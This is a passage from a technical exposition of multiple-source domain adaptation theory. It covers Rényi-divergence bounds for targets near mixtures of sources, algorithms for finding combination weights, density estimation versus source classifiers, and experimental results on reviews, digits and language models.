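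On a target that is an even mixture of separate sources, the subtraction lowers the bound to about the largest $\epsilon_i$. On a target that is just one of those sources, both terms vanish and the bound is no lower than the limit for fixed weights. If the models are perfect, no choice of weights could do better than $\log k$ on all $k$ sources, because a generative model's probabilities sum to 1. At least one of $k$ separate sets of texts therefore receives a probability of no more than $1/k$, and the divergence from that source is at least $\log k$. A model that labels inputs has no such constraint, because its label for one input doesn't restrict its label for another. In the two-point case of Mansour and colleagues, every fixed average has a risk of 1/2, but the distribution-weighted combination with any positive weights labels both inputs correctly and so has zero risk on every mixture.

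## Targets near the mixtures, measured by density ratios

The fixed-point theorem covers only targets that are exact mixtures of the sources, and a real review feed will hardly ever be one. In their paper on the Rényi divergence, Mansour and colleagues extend the guarantee to any target, with a bound that grows as the target moves away from the nearest mixture. Here $T(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ under the target, and for now we keep the common labelling rule $f$.

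### The Rényi divergence

A hypothesis can have a higher risk on $T$ than on another domain $Q$ only because $T$ produces some inputs more often than $Q$ does. The density ratio $T(x)/Q(x)$ measures how much more often. The Rényi divergence condenses this ratio into one number. It has a parameter $\alpha$, its order, which is greater than 1 in everything that follows, and it is easiest to read through its exponential,

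$$d_\alpha(T\|Q)=\Big[\sum_xT(x)\Big(\frac{T(x)}{Q(x)}\Big)^{\alpha-1}\Big]^{\frac1{\alpha-1}}.$$

The divergence is the logarithm of $d_\alpha$. For $\alpha=2$, $d_\alpha$ is the plain average of the density ratio over inputs drawn from the target. A larger $\alpha$ gives large ratios more influence, and at $\alpha=\infty$, $d_\alpha$ is the largest ratio over all inputs.

van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, collect the properties of this family. The divergence never decreases as $\alpha$ grows, so $d_\alpha$ lies between 1 and the largest ratio, and it equals 1 only if the two distributions are the same. It is infinite as soon as $T$ produces an input that $Q$ never produces, however rarely. The converse does no harm, since $Q$ may produce any number of inputs that $T$ lacks. "Distance" is therefore a loose word for it, because exchanging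 $T$ and $Q$ generally changes the value.

The distance from a target to the convex hull is its distance to the nearest mixture,

$$d_\alpha(T)=\min_\lambda d_\alpha(T\|D_\lambda).$$

### From the distance to a bound

Take any hypothesis $h$, write $\ell(x)=L(h(x),f(x))$ for its loss at $x$, and let $M$ be the largest possible loss. The derivation multiplies and divides each term of the risk by a power of $Q(x)$ and then applies Hölder's inequality, which for $\alpha=2$ is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

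$$\begin{aligned}R_T(h)&=\sum_x\frac{T(x)}{Q(x)^{\frac{\alpha-1}\alpha}}\cdot Q(x)^{\frac{\alpha-1}\alpha}\,\ell(x)\\&\le\Big[\sum_x\frac{T(x)^\alpha}{Q(x)^{\alpha-1}}\Big]^{\frac1\alpha}\Big[\sum_xQ(x)\,\ell(x)^{\frac\alpha{\alpha-1}}\Big]^{\frac{\alpha-1}\alpha}.\end{aligned}$$

The first bracket, with its exponent, is $d_\alpha(T\|Q)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$. In the second, $\ell^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)}$ is $\ell$ times $\ell^{1/(\alpha-1)}$, which is at most $\ell\,M^{1/(\alpha-1)}$. What remains of the sum is the risk of $h$ on $Q$, so

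$$R_T(h)\le\big(d_\alpha(T\|Q)\,R_Q(h)\big)^{\frac{\alpha-1}\alpha}M^{\frac1\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha=\infty$ this becomes $R_T(h)\le d_\infty(T\|Q)\,R_Q(h)$. If no input is more than twice as probable under the target as under $Q$, the target risk is at most twice the risk under $Q$.

So far there are no sources in the argument. To bring them in, let $Q$ be the mixture nearest to the target and look for a hypothesis with low risk there. A learner who knows the target's input distribution can compute the weights $\lambda$ of the nearest mixture and use the distribution-weighted combination with $z=\lambda$, whose risk on $D_\lambda$ is at most $\epsilon$. Hence

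$$R_T(h_\lambda)\le\big(d_\alpha(T)\,\epsilon\big)^{\frac{\alpha-1}\alpha}M^{\frac1\alpha}.$$

A learner who knows nothing about the target cannot find the nearest mixture, but does not need to. The fixed-point rule of Mansour and colleagues has risk at most $\epsilon+\delta$ on every mixture, including the one nearest the target. The same bound therefore holds with $\epsilon+\delta$ in place of $\epsilon$, and $\delta$ can be made arbitrarily small. Not knowing the target thus barely loosens the bound, but it is a greater disadvantage in practice because finding the fixed point requires labels.

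If the target lies in the hull, $d_\alpha(T)=1$ for every $\alpha$, and letting $\alpha$ go to infinity recovers the bound of $\epsilon$. A finite $\alpha$ gives a different bound, such as $\sqrt{\epsilon M}$ at $\alpha=2$, which is 0.316 for $\epsilon=0.1$ and $M=1$.

Finite orders are useful when a few rare inputs have very large ratios. Suppose a phrase appears in one in a million texts in the nearest mixture and one in a thousand in the target, while all other texts keep their relative frequencies. The largest ratio is 1,000, so with $\epsilon=0.01$ the bound at $\alpha=\infty$ is 10, which is useless for an error rate. The average ratio is only about 2, and the bound at $\alpha=2$ is about 0.14. Since the inequality holds for every $\alpha$, one can use the order that gives the lowest bound. Even the bound of 0.14 is loose here, because being wrong on every text with the phrase adds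 at most 0.001 to the risk, so the true risk cannot exceed 0.011.

### What the bound covers in the running example

For the target that produces only $a$, the nearest mixture is $D_1$, and the density ratio at $a$ is the 10/9 from the first section, about 1.11. Since the target produces nothing else, $d_\alpha$ has this value at every order. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $M=1$, the bound is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}\approx0.111\ \text{ at }\alpha=\infty,\qquad\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{0.9}}\approx0.333\ \text{ at }\alpha=2.$$

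The distribution-weighted combination with equal weights outputs 0.9 at $a$, so its actual loss is 0.1. A learner who knew the target would set $z=(1,0)$, which uses only $h_1$ and gives a loss of 0.

The table adds two targets that contain $c$. It uses the smoothed rule, which outputs 1/2 at $c$, and ignores the negligible effect of smoothing elsewhere.

| Target | $d_\alpha$ to the hull | Bound, $\alpha=\infty$ | Bound, $\alpha=2$ | Actual loss |
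|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ equally often | 1 | 0.1 | 0.316 | 0.1 |
| $a$ only | 1.11 | 0.111 | 0.333 | 0.1 |
| 99% $a$ and $b$ equally often, 1% $c$ | infinite | none | none | 0.104 |
| $c$ only | infinite | none | none | 0.5 |

Having no bound is reasonable for the target with $c$ alone, but for the target with 1% of $c$ it is an artefact of the method, since those inputs can add at most 0.01 to the risk. The remedy is to set such inputs aside, assume the full loss $M$ on them, and apply the bound to the rest.

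A target can thus lie outside the hull and still have a useful guarantee, provided that its inputs are not too rare in the sources. The "$a$ only" target is an example of a common type, a selection from a single source. van Erven and Harremoës show that if $T$ is $Q$ restricted to some set of inputs, then $d_\alpha(T\|Q)$ is 1 divided by the probability of that set under $Q$, at every order. Suppose the kitchen model errs on 4% of kitchen reviews and the company wants to use it for a shop that sells only knives. If half of all kitchen reviews are about knives, the error rate at the knife shop is at most 8%. If only one in twenty is, the bound is 80%, and the error rate could be that high, because nearly all of the model's mistakes might concern knives.

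Rényi divergences add over independent parts of an input, so their exponentials multiply and can become very large for long inputs. Suppose reviews in one source and in the target each consist of 100 independently drawn words, and $d_\alpha$ is 1.1 for a single word. Then $d_\alpha$ for a whole review is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. Words in real reviews are not independent, but small differences in vocabulary can still add up to a very large density ratio between whole texts.

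Measuring the distance on the pair of prediction and true label, instead of on the text $x$, can reduce it. The derivation still works because the loss depends only on that pair, and discarding the other information never increases a divergence. The distance may then be small even if the texts differ greatly. However, computing it requires the target's labels, and with those the learner could measure the risk directly.

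### How tight the bound is

Mansour and colleagues also prove a lower bound. They let all the sources be the same distribution $Q$ and all the source models the same hypothesis $h$, so that every sensible way of combining the models returns $h$. The loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and $h$ errs with probability $\epsilon$ on $Q$. The target is built to hurt this model. It multiplies the probability of every input on which $h$ is wrong by some $r\ge1$ and scales down the other inputs so that the total remains 1. The error rate on the target is then $r\epsilon$, and

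$$d_\alpha(T\|Q)^{\alpha-1}=r^\alpha\epsilon+(1-r\epsilon)\Big(\frac{1-r\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}\Big)^{\alpha-1}\le r^\alpha\epsilon+1.$$

If the target may be at most a distance $s$ from $Q$, one can choose $r$ so that the right-hand side equals $s^{\alpha-1}$. This gives an error rate of

$$r\epsilon=\big(s^{\alpha-1}-1\big)^{\frac1\alpha}\,\epsilon^{\frac{\alpha-1}\alpha},$$

as long as $r$ is at least 1 and $r\epsilon$ at most 1. The upper bound is $(s\epsilon)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$, so the error rate in the construction is $(1-s^{-(\alpha-1)})^{1/\alpha}$ times the upper bound. For any fixed $s$ above 1, this fraction approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows. At $\alpha=\infty$ there is no gap at all, provided $s\epsilon\le1$, since multiplying the probability of every error by $s$ multiplies the risk by exactly $s$.

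At $\alpha=2$ one can also compute the true worst case. Among all targets that give the model's errors a total probability $p$, the closest to $Q$ keeps $Q$'s relative frequencies within the errors and within the rest. Its distance from $Q$ is $1+(p-\epsilon)^2/(\epsilon(1-\epsilon))$. Setting this equal to $s$ and solving for $p$ gives a largest possible error rate of $\epsilon+\sqrt{(s-1)\,\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}$. For $\epsilon=0.1$ the three quantities compare as follows.

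| Distance $s$ at $\alpha=2$ | Guaranteed by the lower bound | True worst case | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | 0.105 | 0.2 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.316 | 0.4 | 0.447 |
| 5 | 0.632 | 0.7 | 0.707 |
| 10 | 0.949 | 1 | 1 |

The upper bound is nearly exact for distant targets but fairly loose near the hull, where the order $\alpha=\infty$ often gives a better bound. At a distance of 10, the worst target contains only examples that the model gets wrong.

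The construction limits what anyone can conclude from the distance alone, but it doesn't imply that a typical target at that distance is that bad. A target could just as well move probability away from the model's errors, as "$a$ only" does for $h_1$, which would lower the risk. The distance measures how far the inputs have shifted, not whether they have shifted towards inputs that the model handles badly.

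### Sources that label differently

If each source has its own labelling rule $f_i$, and every $f_i$ differs from the target's rule $f$ by at most $\delta'$ on the target, the bound for a known mixture rises from $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon+k\delta'$, as the previous section noted. Mansour and colleagues prove that the penalty is the same outside the hull. For a loss that obeys the triangle inequality and is convex in both arguments, they show for any weights $\lambda$ that

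$$R_T(h_\lambda)\le\big(d_\alpha(T\|D_\lambda)\,\epsilon\big)^{\frac{\alpha-1}\alpha}M^{\frac1\alpha}+k\delta'.$$

The proof combines the labelling rules with the same weights as the models, which gives an intermediate function $f_\lambda$. On $D_\lambda$ the combined model differs from $f_\lambda$ by at most $\epsilon$, and the Hölder argument turns this into a bound on the target. On the target $f_\lambda$ differs from $f$ by at most $k\delta'$, because the proof replaces every weight by 1 and adds up the $k$ disagreements. This step can be exact, because the disagreements do add up if the rules fail on separate groups of target inputs and each source has nearly all the weight exactly where its own rule fails. The squared loss satisfies the triangle inequality only with an extra factor of 2, which doubles both terms of the bound.

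The distance in this theorem is to $D_\lambda$, the mixture with the rule's own weights. A learner who knows the target can choose $\lambda$ to give the nearest mixture, but one who must fix $\lambda$ in advance may get a mixture farther from the target.

When label probabilities differ, Hoffman and colleagues replace $\epsilon$ with a quantity that also comes from a Rényi divergence, here between the target's label probabilities and each source's. For targets outside the hull, they multiply this quantity by the distance between input distributions. The replacement suits labels that are partly a matter of chance, for instance if 80% of buyers who call a radio "decent" recommend it in one shop and 70% in another. It is unsuitable for outright contradictions. If "It put me to sleep" is always a complaint in the book reviews and always praise in the target, the ratio of label probabilities is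 infinite and so is the bound. The additive penalty $k\delta'$ remains finite in that case.

### Experiments outside the hull

Mansour and colleagues first tested the rule on artificial data. They placed four round clusters of points in the plane, centred at $(1,1)$, $(-1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and labelled each point by the sign of the product of its coordinates. One source mixed the first, second and third clusters equally, and the other mixed the first, third and fourth equally. The target mixed all four in proportions that no mixture of the sources can match. They drew 5,000 points from each distribution, trained a linear classifier on each source, and repeated this on 100 random datasets.

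Each classifier misclassifies every target point in at least one quadrant. In each quadrant, the distribution-weighted combination relies mostly on the model whose source covers that quadrant. As the weight $\lambda$ on the first source increased from 0 to 1, the squared error followed a curve of the same shape as the Rényi divergence between the target and $D_\lambda$, as expected from the bound. The errors were between 0.5 and 1.5, and always predicting 0 would give an error of 1, so the result is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the accuracy of the combination.

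The tests on Amazon reviews had a similar design. One source was an equal mixture of electronics, kitchen and DVD reviews, the other was an equal mixture of electronics, kitchen and book reviews, and the target mixed all four kinds equally. Mansour and colleagues trained each source model on 2,000 reviews and tested on 2,666. They estimated the input probabilities with bigram language models, which give each word a probability based on the word before it. Over 100 random splits, the combination improved on both source models by a margin they call significant. However, all the plotted squared errors lie between 1.6 and 1.8, so the gain was at most 0.2.

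In both designs the target is close to the hull. The equal mixture of the two sources gives two of the four components weight 1/3 and the other two weight 1/6, while the target gives all four weight 1/4. Any input is therefore at most 1.5 times as probable in the target as in that mixture, and at $\alpha=\infty$ the bound is at most $1.5\,\epsilon$.

The target in their last test was much further away. They trained each source model on 1,000 reviews of a single kind, and the target was an equal mixture of 2,000 reviews from the two remaining kinds.

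| Source models | Target |
|---|---|
| DVDs; books | kitchen goods and electronics |
| electronics; books | kitchen goods and DVDs |
| DVDs; electronics | books and kitchen goods |

Mansour and colleagues report that the combination can do significantly better than either source model here too, with all errors between 1.9 and 2.3. This is encouraging because the design does not keep the target near the hull. But they plotted the divergence only for the artificial data, so the review tests show that the method can work, but not that the bound explains why. The choice of vocabulary also helped, because they kept only the 3,900 words that occurred at least twice and in all four kinds of review, which removed many words that could have made a density ratio infinite. That selection requires reviews from the target domain, so a company with no travel reviews could not have made it for a travel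 target.

### A distance nobody can measure in advance

Nobody can compute $d_\alpha(T)$ for an unseen target, so Cortes and colleagues assume that the target lies in the convex hull or relatively close to it. A different distance, such as the H-divergence, avoids density ratios but still requires data from both domains.

A company can still use the bound to work out which targets would keep the error within a chosen limit. If its source models err at most 4% of the time on their own domains and it can tolerate 10%, it may use the combined model on any target whose inputs are at most 2.5 times as frequent as in some mixture of the sources. It can't verify this condition for travel reviews it has never seen, but it can consider whether the condition is plausible. For phrases that only travellers write, it plainly is not. The calculation also assumes that the source densities are exact, and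 errors in estimating them weaken the guarantee further.

A little target data does not fully solve the problem either. Chakraborty and Maity (2026), in *The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, study the related task of estimating $p$ parameters from $n_0$ target observations and $n$ observations from each of a fixed number of sources (at least two). They prove that not knowing which source is closer to the target can multiply the squared error by a factor of order $n/(pn_0)$ whenever that ratio exceeds 1.

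## Finding the weights and estimating the densities

To use the fixed-point rule, a learner has to find $z$ and estimate the source densities $D_i(x)$. In 2018, Hoffman and colleagues gave an algorithm for finding $z$ and worked out how much errors in the estimated densities worsen the predictions. Two years later, Cortes and colleagues showed that a learner doesn't need the densities.

### From a fixed point to a minimization problem

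At the fixed point, no source has a risk $R_i(z)$ noticeably above the weighted average of all the risks. Hoffman and colleagues look for weights with this property by solving

$$\min_z\;\max_i\;\Big[R_i(z)-\sum_jz_jR_j(z)\Big].$$

The quantity being minimized, called the gap here, is never negative, because the largest of several numbers is at least as large as any weighted average of them. The fixed-point argument shows that a suitable choice of $z$ can make the gap as small as one likes. The best possible value is therefore known in advance to be zero, which is unusual for an optimization problem and will be useful below.

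The gap also measures how far a given $z$ falls short of the guarantee. The weighted average is the risk on the matching mixture $D_z$, which is at most $\epsilon+\eta M$, so the risk on any mixture is at most $\epsilon+\eta M$ plus the gap. In the earlier example, $D_1$ produces only $a$, $D_2$ produces $a$ one time in ten, and both models have a risk of 0.1.

| $z$ | Risk on $D_1$ | Risk on $D_2$ | Weighted average | Gap |
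|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.182 | 0.018 | 0.100 | 0.082 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 0.101 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.001 |

### The difference of two convex functions

The gap is not convex in $z$, so a method that only moves downhill could stop at a poor solution. Hoffman and colleagues show that it nevertheless has a manageable form, which is easiest to see for cross-entropy. Let $h_i(x,y)$ be the probability that model $i$ gives to label $y$, and write the combined rule as a fraction $J_z/K_z$, with

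$$J_z=\sum_i\Big(z_iD_i+\frac{\eta U}{k}\Big)h_i,\qquad K_z=\sum_iz_iD_i+\eta U,$$

where every term is a function of $(x,y)$ and $U$ is now uniform over such pairs. Both $J_z$ and $K_z$ are linear in $z$ apart from a constant. The loss is $-\log(J_z/K_z)=-\log J_z+\log K_z$. The first term is convex in $z$ and the second is concave, so the loss is one convex function minus another. Subtracting the weighted average keeps this form. Since $\sum_jz_jD_j=K_z-\eta U$, the bracket in the minimization problem equals $u_i(z)-v_i(z)$, where

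$$\begin{aligned}u_i(z)&=-\sum_{x,y}(D_i+\eta U)\log J_z,\\v_i(z)&=\sum_{x,y}\Big[K_z\log\frac{K_z}{J_z}-(D_i+\eta U)\log K_z\Big],\end{aligned}$$

and both functions are convex. The squared loss needs an extra step. Hoffman and colleagues add $-2M\log K_z$ to the squared error at each input and subtract it again. This term curves upwards strongly enough to make the sum convex, because the squared error never exceeds $M$.

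The algorithm starts from any $z_0$ and repeats two steps:

1. At the current point $z_t$, replace each $v_i$ by its tangent. What remains, $u_i$ minus a linear function, is convex.
2. Find the $z$ that minimizes the largest of these convex functions, and call it $z_{t+1}$.

A convex function lies on or above its tangents, so replacing $v_i$ with its tangent at $z_t$ can only raise $u_i-v_i$, and it changes nothing at $z_t$. A new point that lowers the resulting approximation therefore lowers the true gap by at least as much, and the gap never increases from one round to the next.

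This procedure is only guaranteed to converge to a stationary point, where small changes in $z$ bring no further improvement. That point may not be the global minimum. If the gap there is close to zero, the search has succeeded; otherwise, the learner can start again from a different point. In tests on artificial data with known densities, Hoffman and colleagues reached a gap of zero from every starting point they tried, for both losses, but they did not prove that this always happens.

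Computing the risks $R_i(z)$ requires a small amount of labelled data, because only $k$ numbers have to be fitted. For digit recognition, Hoffman and colleagues used 200 labelled images from each source, and they report that solving a problem of this size takes seconds on one processor. For product reviews, they used no labels. They drew 10,000 sentences from a language model of each source and labelled each sentence with the average prediction of the source models whose samples contained it. This is close to picking an arbitrary consistent labelling function, and the $3\epsilon+\delta$ bound for that case does not cover the squared loss.

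### Labels that are partly a matter of chance

When label probabilities differ between domains, Hoffman and colleagues replace $\epsilon$ in the bound with a quantity $\epsilon_T$. Write $q_i(y\mid x)$ for the label probabilities in source $i$ and $q_T(y\mid x)$ for those in the target. If the weights depend only on the input, as in the original rule, and the target's inputs follow some mixture of the sources' input distributions, then the risk is at most $\epsilon_T+\delta$, with

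$$\epsilon_T=\max_i\Big[\sum_xD_i(x)\,d_\alpha\big(q_T(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q_i(\cdot\mid x)\big)^{\alpha-1}\Big]^{\frac1\alpha}\epsilon^{\frac{\alpha-1}\alpha}M^{\frac1\alpha}.$$

As before, $d_\alpha$ is the exponential of the Rényi divergence. At $\alpha=\infty$, $\epsilon_T$ is $\epsilon$ times the largest ratio of a label's probability in the target to its probability in a source. If 80% of buyers who call a radio "decent" recommend it in the sources and 70% do in the target, the probability of not recommending it is 0.2 in the sources and 0.3 in the target, so $\epsilon_T$ is $1.5\,\epsilon$ unless another text has a larger ratio.

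For models that output probabilities, Hoffman and colleagues also define a rule whose weights depend on both the input and the label, using $D_i(x,y)$ in place of $D_i(x)$. Its risk is at most $\epsilon+\delta$ on every mixture of the joint distributions, however much the labels for the same input differ between sources. The proof is the same, with the pair $(x,y)$ replacing the input.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the rule's outputs need not sum to 1. Take two sources that each consist of the single sentence "It put me to sleep", which is always a complaint in the book reviews and always praise in the hotel reviews. Each source's model gives that source's label probability 1. Only the book source produces the sentence with the label "complaint", so for that pair the rule relies on the book model and outputs 1. For the label "praise" it relies on the hotel model and also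 outputs 1. The cross-entropy is zero on both sources, but the two outputs sum to 2, so they are not a valid prediction. Dividing by the sum gives each label probability 1/2 and a loss of $\log2$. With $k$ such sources the loss is $\log k$, which Hoffman and colleagues state as a lower bound for the normalized rule when label probabilities differ between sources. No other predictor could do better on all of the sources, because the source can't be inferred from the sentence.

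Normalizing does no harm if all domains share the same label probabilities. Hoffman and colleagues prove a bound of $\epsilon+\delta$ for the normalized rule in that case, provided that every source gives every labelled input at least $\mu$ times its uniform probability, for some $\mu>0$. The outputs then sum to at most $1+\eta|\mathcal Y|/\mu$ before normalization, where $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of labels, so dividing by the sum adds at most $\eta|\mathcal Y|/\mu$ to the loss, and the learner can make $\eta$ small. The condition on the sources is demanding because it requires every label to be possible for every input, which excludes any fixed labelling rule. Weights that depend only on the input make normalization unnecessary, because a weighted average of probability distributions is already a probability distribution. Hoffman and colleagues used such weights in their image experiments.

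### The cost of wrong densities

Suppose the learner has only estimates $\hat D_i$ of the source densities. The argument of Hoffman and colleagues treats the estimates as if they were the sources. Model $i$ has risk at most $\epsilon$ on $D_i$, and the Hölder argument from the previous section limits its risk on $\hat D_i$. The fixed-point theorem then gives a rule that does well on every mixture of the estimates, and a second use of the Hölder argument carries the bound over to the target. At $\alpha=\infty$ the result is

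$$R_T\le\Big(\epsilon\,\max_id_\infty(\hat D_i\|D_i)+\delta\Big)\,\min_\lambda d_\infty(T\|\hat D_\lambda).$$

In the running example, suppose the learner estimates that each source assigns its typical phrase probability 0.8 instead of the true 0.9. Then $\hat D_1$ assigns $b$ twice its true probability, so the first factor is 0.2. If the target is $D_1$, the second factor is $0.9/0.8$ and the bound is 0.225. By symmetry, the fixed point has equal weights. With these weights, the combined model outputs 0.8 at $a$ and 0.2 at $b$, and its actual risk is 0.2. The bound is nearly exact, and a moderate error in the densities has doubled the risk.

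The two divergences are taken in opposite directions, so the estimates must satisfy two conditions. Some mixture of them must cover every input that the target can produce, and no estimate may give probability to an input that its source never produces. In their 2017 paper, Hoffman and colleagues write that many common methods meet both conditions, including kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability around each data point. But a Gaussian bump has positive density everywhere, so it meets the second condition only if the source can produce every possible input. Even if both conditions hold, small differences per word multiply over a whole review, so the ratio between a simple language model and the true distribution of reviews is probably so large that the bound is useless.

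In practice, rough density estimates are often good enough because the rule depends only on the ratios between the densities. If all the estimates at some input are too high by the same factor, that factor cancels and the weights are still right.

### Classifying inputs by source

Cortes and colleagues make direct use of this cancellation. They train a classifier to say which source an input came from, using unlabelled inputs from all the sources. If each source contributes equally, Bayes' rule gives the true probability that $x$ came from source $i$ as

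$$Q(i\mid x)=\frac{D_i(x)/k}{\sum_jD_j(x)/k}=\frac{D_i(x)}{S(x)},\qquad S(x)=\sum_jD_j(x).$$

Substituting $D_i(x)=Q(i\mid x)\,S(x)$ into the distribution-weighted rule turns its weights into

$$\frac{z_iD_i(x)}{\sum_jz_jD_j(x)}=\frac{z_iQ(i\mid x)\,S(x)}{\sum_jz_jQ(j\mid x)\,S(x)}=\frac{z_iQ(i\mid x)}{\sum_jz_jQ(j\mid x)}.$$

The total density $S(x)$ has dropped out, and with it everything the sources have in common. A density model of book reviews has to estimate the frequency of "I bought this" accurately, but a classifier can ignore the phrase because it is about as common in kitchen reviews.

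The method also works when the sources supply unequal numbers of inputs. If source $i$ supplies a fraction $s_i$ of the inputs, the classifier's probabilities contain an extra factor $s_i$, which the learner can remove by dividing $z_i$ by $s_i$. An imperfect classifier still corresponds to some set of density estimates, so the previous bound and minimization problem apply to it too. Cortes and colleagues derive a new pair of convex functions for this minimization problem.

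The classifier gives up two advantages of densities. Each source's owner can estimate its density separately, as Hoffman and colleagues point out, but the classifier needs inputs from all the sources in one place. This is difficult for hospitals with strict privacy rules, which Cortes and colleagues mention as an application. The classifier also discards $S(x)$, which could be used to detect an input unlike anything in the sources. For example, given the travellers' phrase $c$, the classifier still divides its probability between books and kitchen goods.

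### How the guarantees compare

Cortes and colleagues derive a bound for each method from $m$ unlabelled inputs in total. For the classifier they use multinomial logistic regression, and for the densities kernel estimation. Leaving out the factors for how well each method could fit with unlimited data, the bounds on any mixture are

$$\underbrace{k\,\epsilon\;e^{C/\sqrt m}}_{\text{source classifier}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\epsilon^{1/4}M^{3/4}\,e^{C'\sqrt{k/m}}}_{\text{kernel densities}}.$$

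The constant $C$ depends on the size of the input features, the regularization and the confidence level, but not on the number of features. The second exponent contains $m/k$ because each density estimate can use only the data from its own source. This exponent also contains a ratio of kernel values that can be infinite for Gaussian kernels.

Cortes and colleagues conclude that their method has the better guarantee, and for realistic numbers it does. With three sources, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $M=1$, the classifier's bound approaches 0.03 as $m$ grows, while the other approaches 0.32. But they overlook the factor $k$ when they describe the classifier's bound as close to $\epsilon$. Even with a perfect classifier and unlimited data, the bound is $k\epsilon$, no better than the one Mansour and colleagues gave for equal weights, which requires no search for $z$. The fourth root in the other bound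 seems to come from the proof more than from the method, because the general inequality that Cortes and colleagues give for both methods yields $\epsilon^{1/4}$ at $\alpha=2$ and a bound proportional to $\epsilon$ at $\alpha=\infty$.

The omitted factors can also be infinite. Logistic regression never assigns a source zero probability, so if an input is impossible under one of the sources, the ratio of the estimated to the true probability is infinite. The guarantee therefore fails for sources that do not overlap, although those should be the easiest to tell apart.

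### Results on reviews and images

Hoffman and colleagues tested their algorithm on three tasks, and Cortes and colleagues repeated two of them and added one. The first task in the table is to recognize digits from three collections (Google Street View house numbers, and handwritten digits from MNIST and USPS). *Office* contains pictures of 31 kinds of office object from Amazon listings, webcams and digital cameras. For reviews, the table gives the squared error on an equal mixture of all four product types, so lower is better. "Joint training" means training one network on the pooled source data.

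| Task | Density weights | Classifier weights | Fixed equal average | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, mean accuracy | 94.7% | 95.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% |
| *Office*, mean accuracy | 84.7% | – | 81.6% | 83.6% |
| Reviews, 2018 | 1.61 | – | 1.74 | – |
| Reviews, 2020 | 1.65 | 1.59 | 1.65 | – |
| Income over $50,000, mean accuracy | 73.3% | 75.3% | – | – |

The 2018 results clearly favour the algorithm. On reviews, the combined model beat the fixed average and all four source models (best error 1.91). It also beat an adaptation method (error 1.82) that used unlabelled reviews from the target and trained a new predictor for every target. On digits, it matched joint training even though it had no access to the pooled training data. The fixed average did badly mainly on house numbers, where its accuracy was 75.7%, because the two models trained on handwritten digits get only about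 one house number in six right.

Every test target in these experiments was a source or a mixture of sources, so the experiments provide no evidence about targets outside the hull. The mean accuracy on digits covers seven test sets, the three collections and their four combinations, but the combinations add little information because their accuracies follow from the accuracies on their parts by the mixture identity. For example, weighting the accuracies on the three collections (91.4%, 98.8% and 95.6%) by test set size gives 93.6%, exactly the reported accuracy on all three together. The comparison with joint training therefore depends only on the results for the three collections. The combined model was 0.5 points ahead on house numbers and 0.3 and 0.4 points behind on the other two.

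On digits, the method of Cortes and colleagues matches the accuracy of each separate source model on its own collection to the last reported decimal (92.3%, 99.2% and 96.6%). Presumably the classifier recognized where almost every image came from and the rule used the right model. The advantage over density weights is harder to judge. Cortes and colleagues took the 94.7% for density weights from the 2018 paper, where the algorithm had 200 labelled images per source to fit $z$, but they gave their own method 1,000. When they varied the amount of data for both methods, the classifier consistently did better.

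When Cortes and colleagues ran both methods themselves on reviews, the density weights only tied with the fixed average, although they had clearly beaten it in 2018. This may be because the 2018 experiment used bigram language models for the densities, while the later one used kernel estimates. Cortes and colleagues also give an artificial example in which kernel estimates fail. One source consists of a wide cluster of points and a narrow one, and the method uses bumps of a single width for both. Near the narrow cluster, the estimates ranked the two sources in the wrong order, so the rule favoured the wrong model. The classifier version reached an accuracy of about 100%.

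The income task uses census records, and its two sources are people with a doctorate and people without one. Classifier weights raised accuracy from 76.4% to 80.5% for people without a doctorate and made no significant difference for people with one.

### Weights for language models

Several recent systems combine specialized language models with weights that depend on the text, but not all of them address an unknown mixture. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a classifier whose source probabilities serve as the weights of several pretrained models. This is the rule of Cortes and colleagues with equal $z_i$, so the bound of $k\epsilon$ applies if the classifier is exact. *Soup-of-Experts* (2025) averages the models' parameters instead of their outputs and needs the mixture weights as an input. In *DLLG* (2026), a small network sets the weights for every token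 and learns from whether the final answer was correct. In one programming example, most of the weight shifted from the mathematics models during the early reasoning to the coding models while the system wrote the program. Training on the correctness of the final answer doesn't aim at equal losses across sources, so the theorems above do not cover it.

The closest successor to the 2018 algorithm is in Cortes and colleagues' 2026 paper on generative models. They search over all possible weights for each text, rather than over $k$ numbers in a fixed formula, and require the combined model's probabilities to sum to 1. The loss on the worst source is convex in these weights, so every stationary point is now a global minimum. Their procedure repeatedly shifts emphasis to the sources with the highest loss and adjusts the weights in response. After $t$ rounds, the worst-source loss of the averaged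 weights exceeds the best achievable value by at most order $\sqrt{\log k/t}$.

That guarantee does not hold for real language models. There are far too many texts to store a weight for each, so a neural network has to compute the weights. The problem is then no longer convex in the network's parameters. Cortes and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the good convergence they observed. The network also needs the whole text before it can set the weights, so it can't be used to generate text one token at a time. They therefore train a second network to imitate the first using only the beginning of the text. In a test on artificial sequences, the second network did almost as well.

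In their largest experiment, Cortes and colleagues used a network of 2.5 million parameters to combine three models of about 1.6 billion parameters each, trained on different kinds of text. The combined model had an average loss per token of 4.734, against 4.829 for a single model of 4.9 billion parameters trained on all the data. The difference is much larger than the reported variation between runs. But a loss of 4.7, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 110 equally likely tokens, is poor for models of this size, so the advantage may not carry over to well-trained ones.

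## Training one model for the worst mixture

The methods described so far combine existing models. If the company has labelled reviews from every source, it can instead train one new model on all of them, without needing the source densities or the weights $z$. It still has to decide how much each source should count in training, and this decision matters most for small sources.

### What pooling guarantees

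The usual method is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which chooses the hypothesis with the lowest average loss on the pooled training data. Suppose that source $i$ supplies a share $w_i$ of that data. Leaving sampling error aside, the pooled risk is $R_{\text{pool}}(h)=\sum_jw_jR_{D_j}(h)$. None of the terms is negative, so no single term exceeds the sum, and therefore

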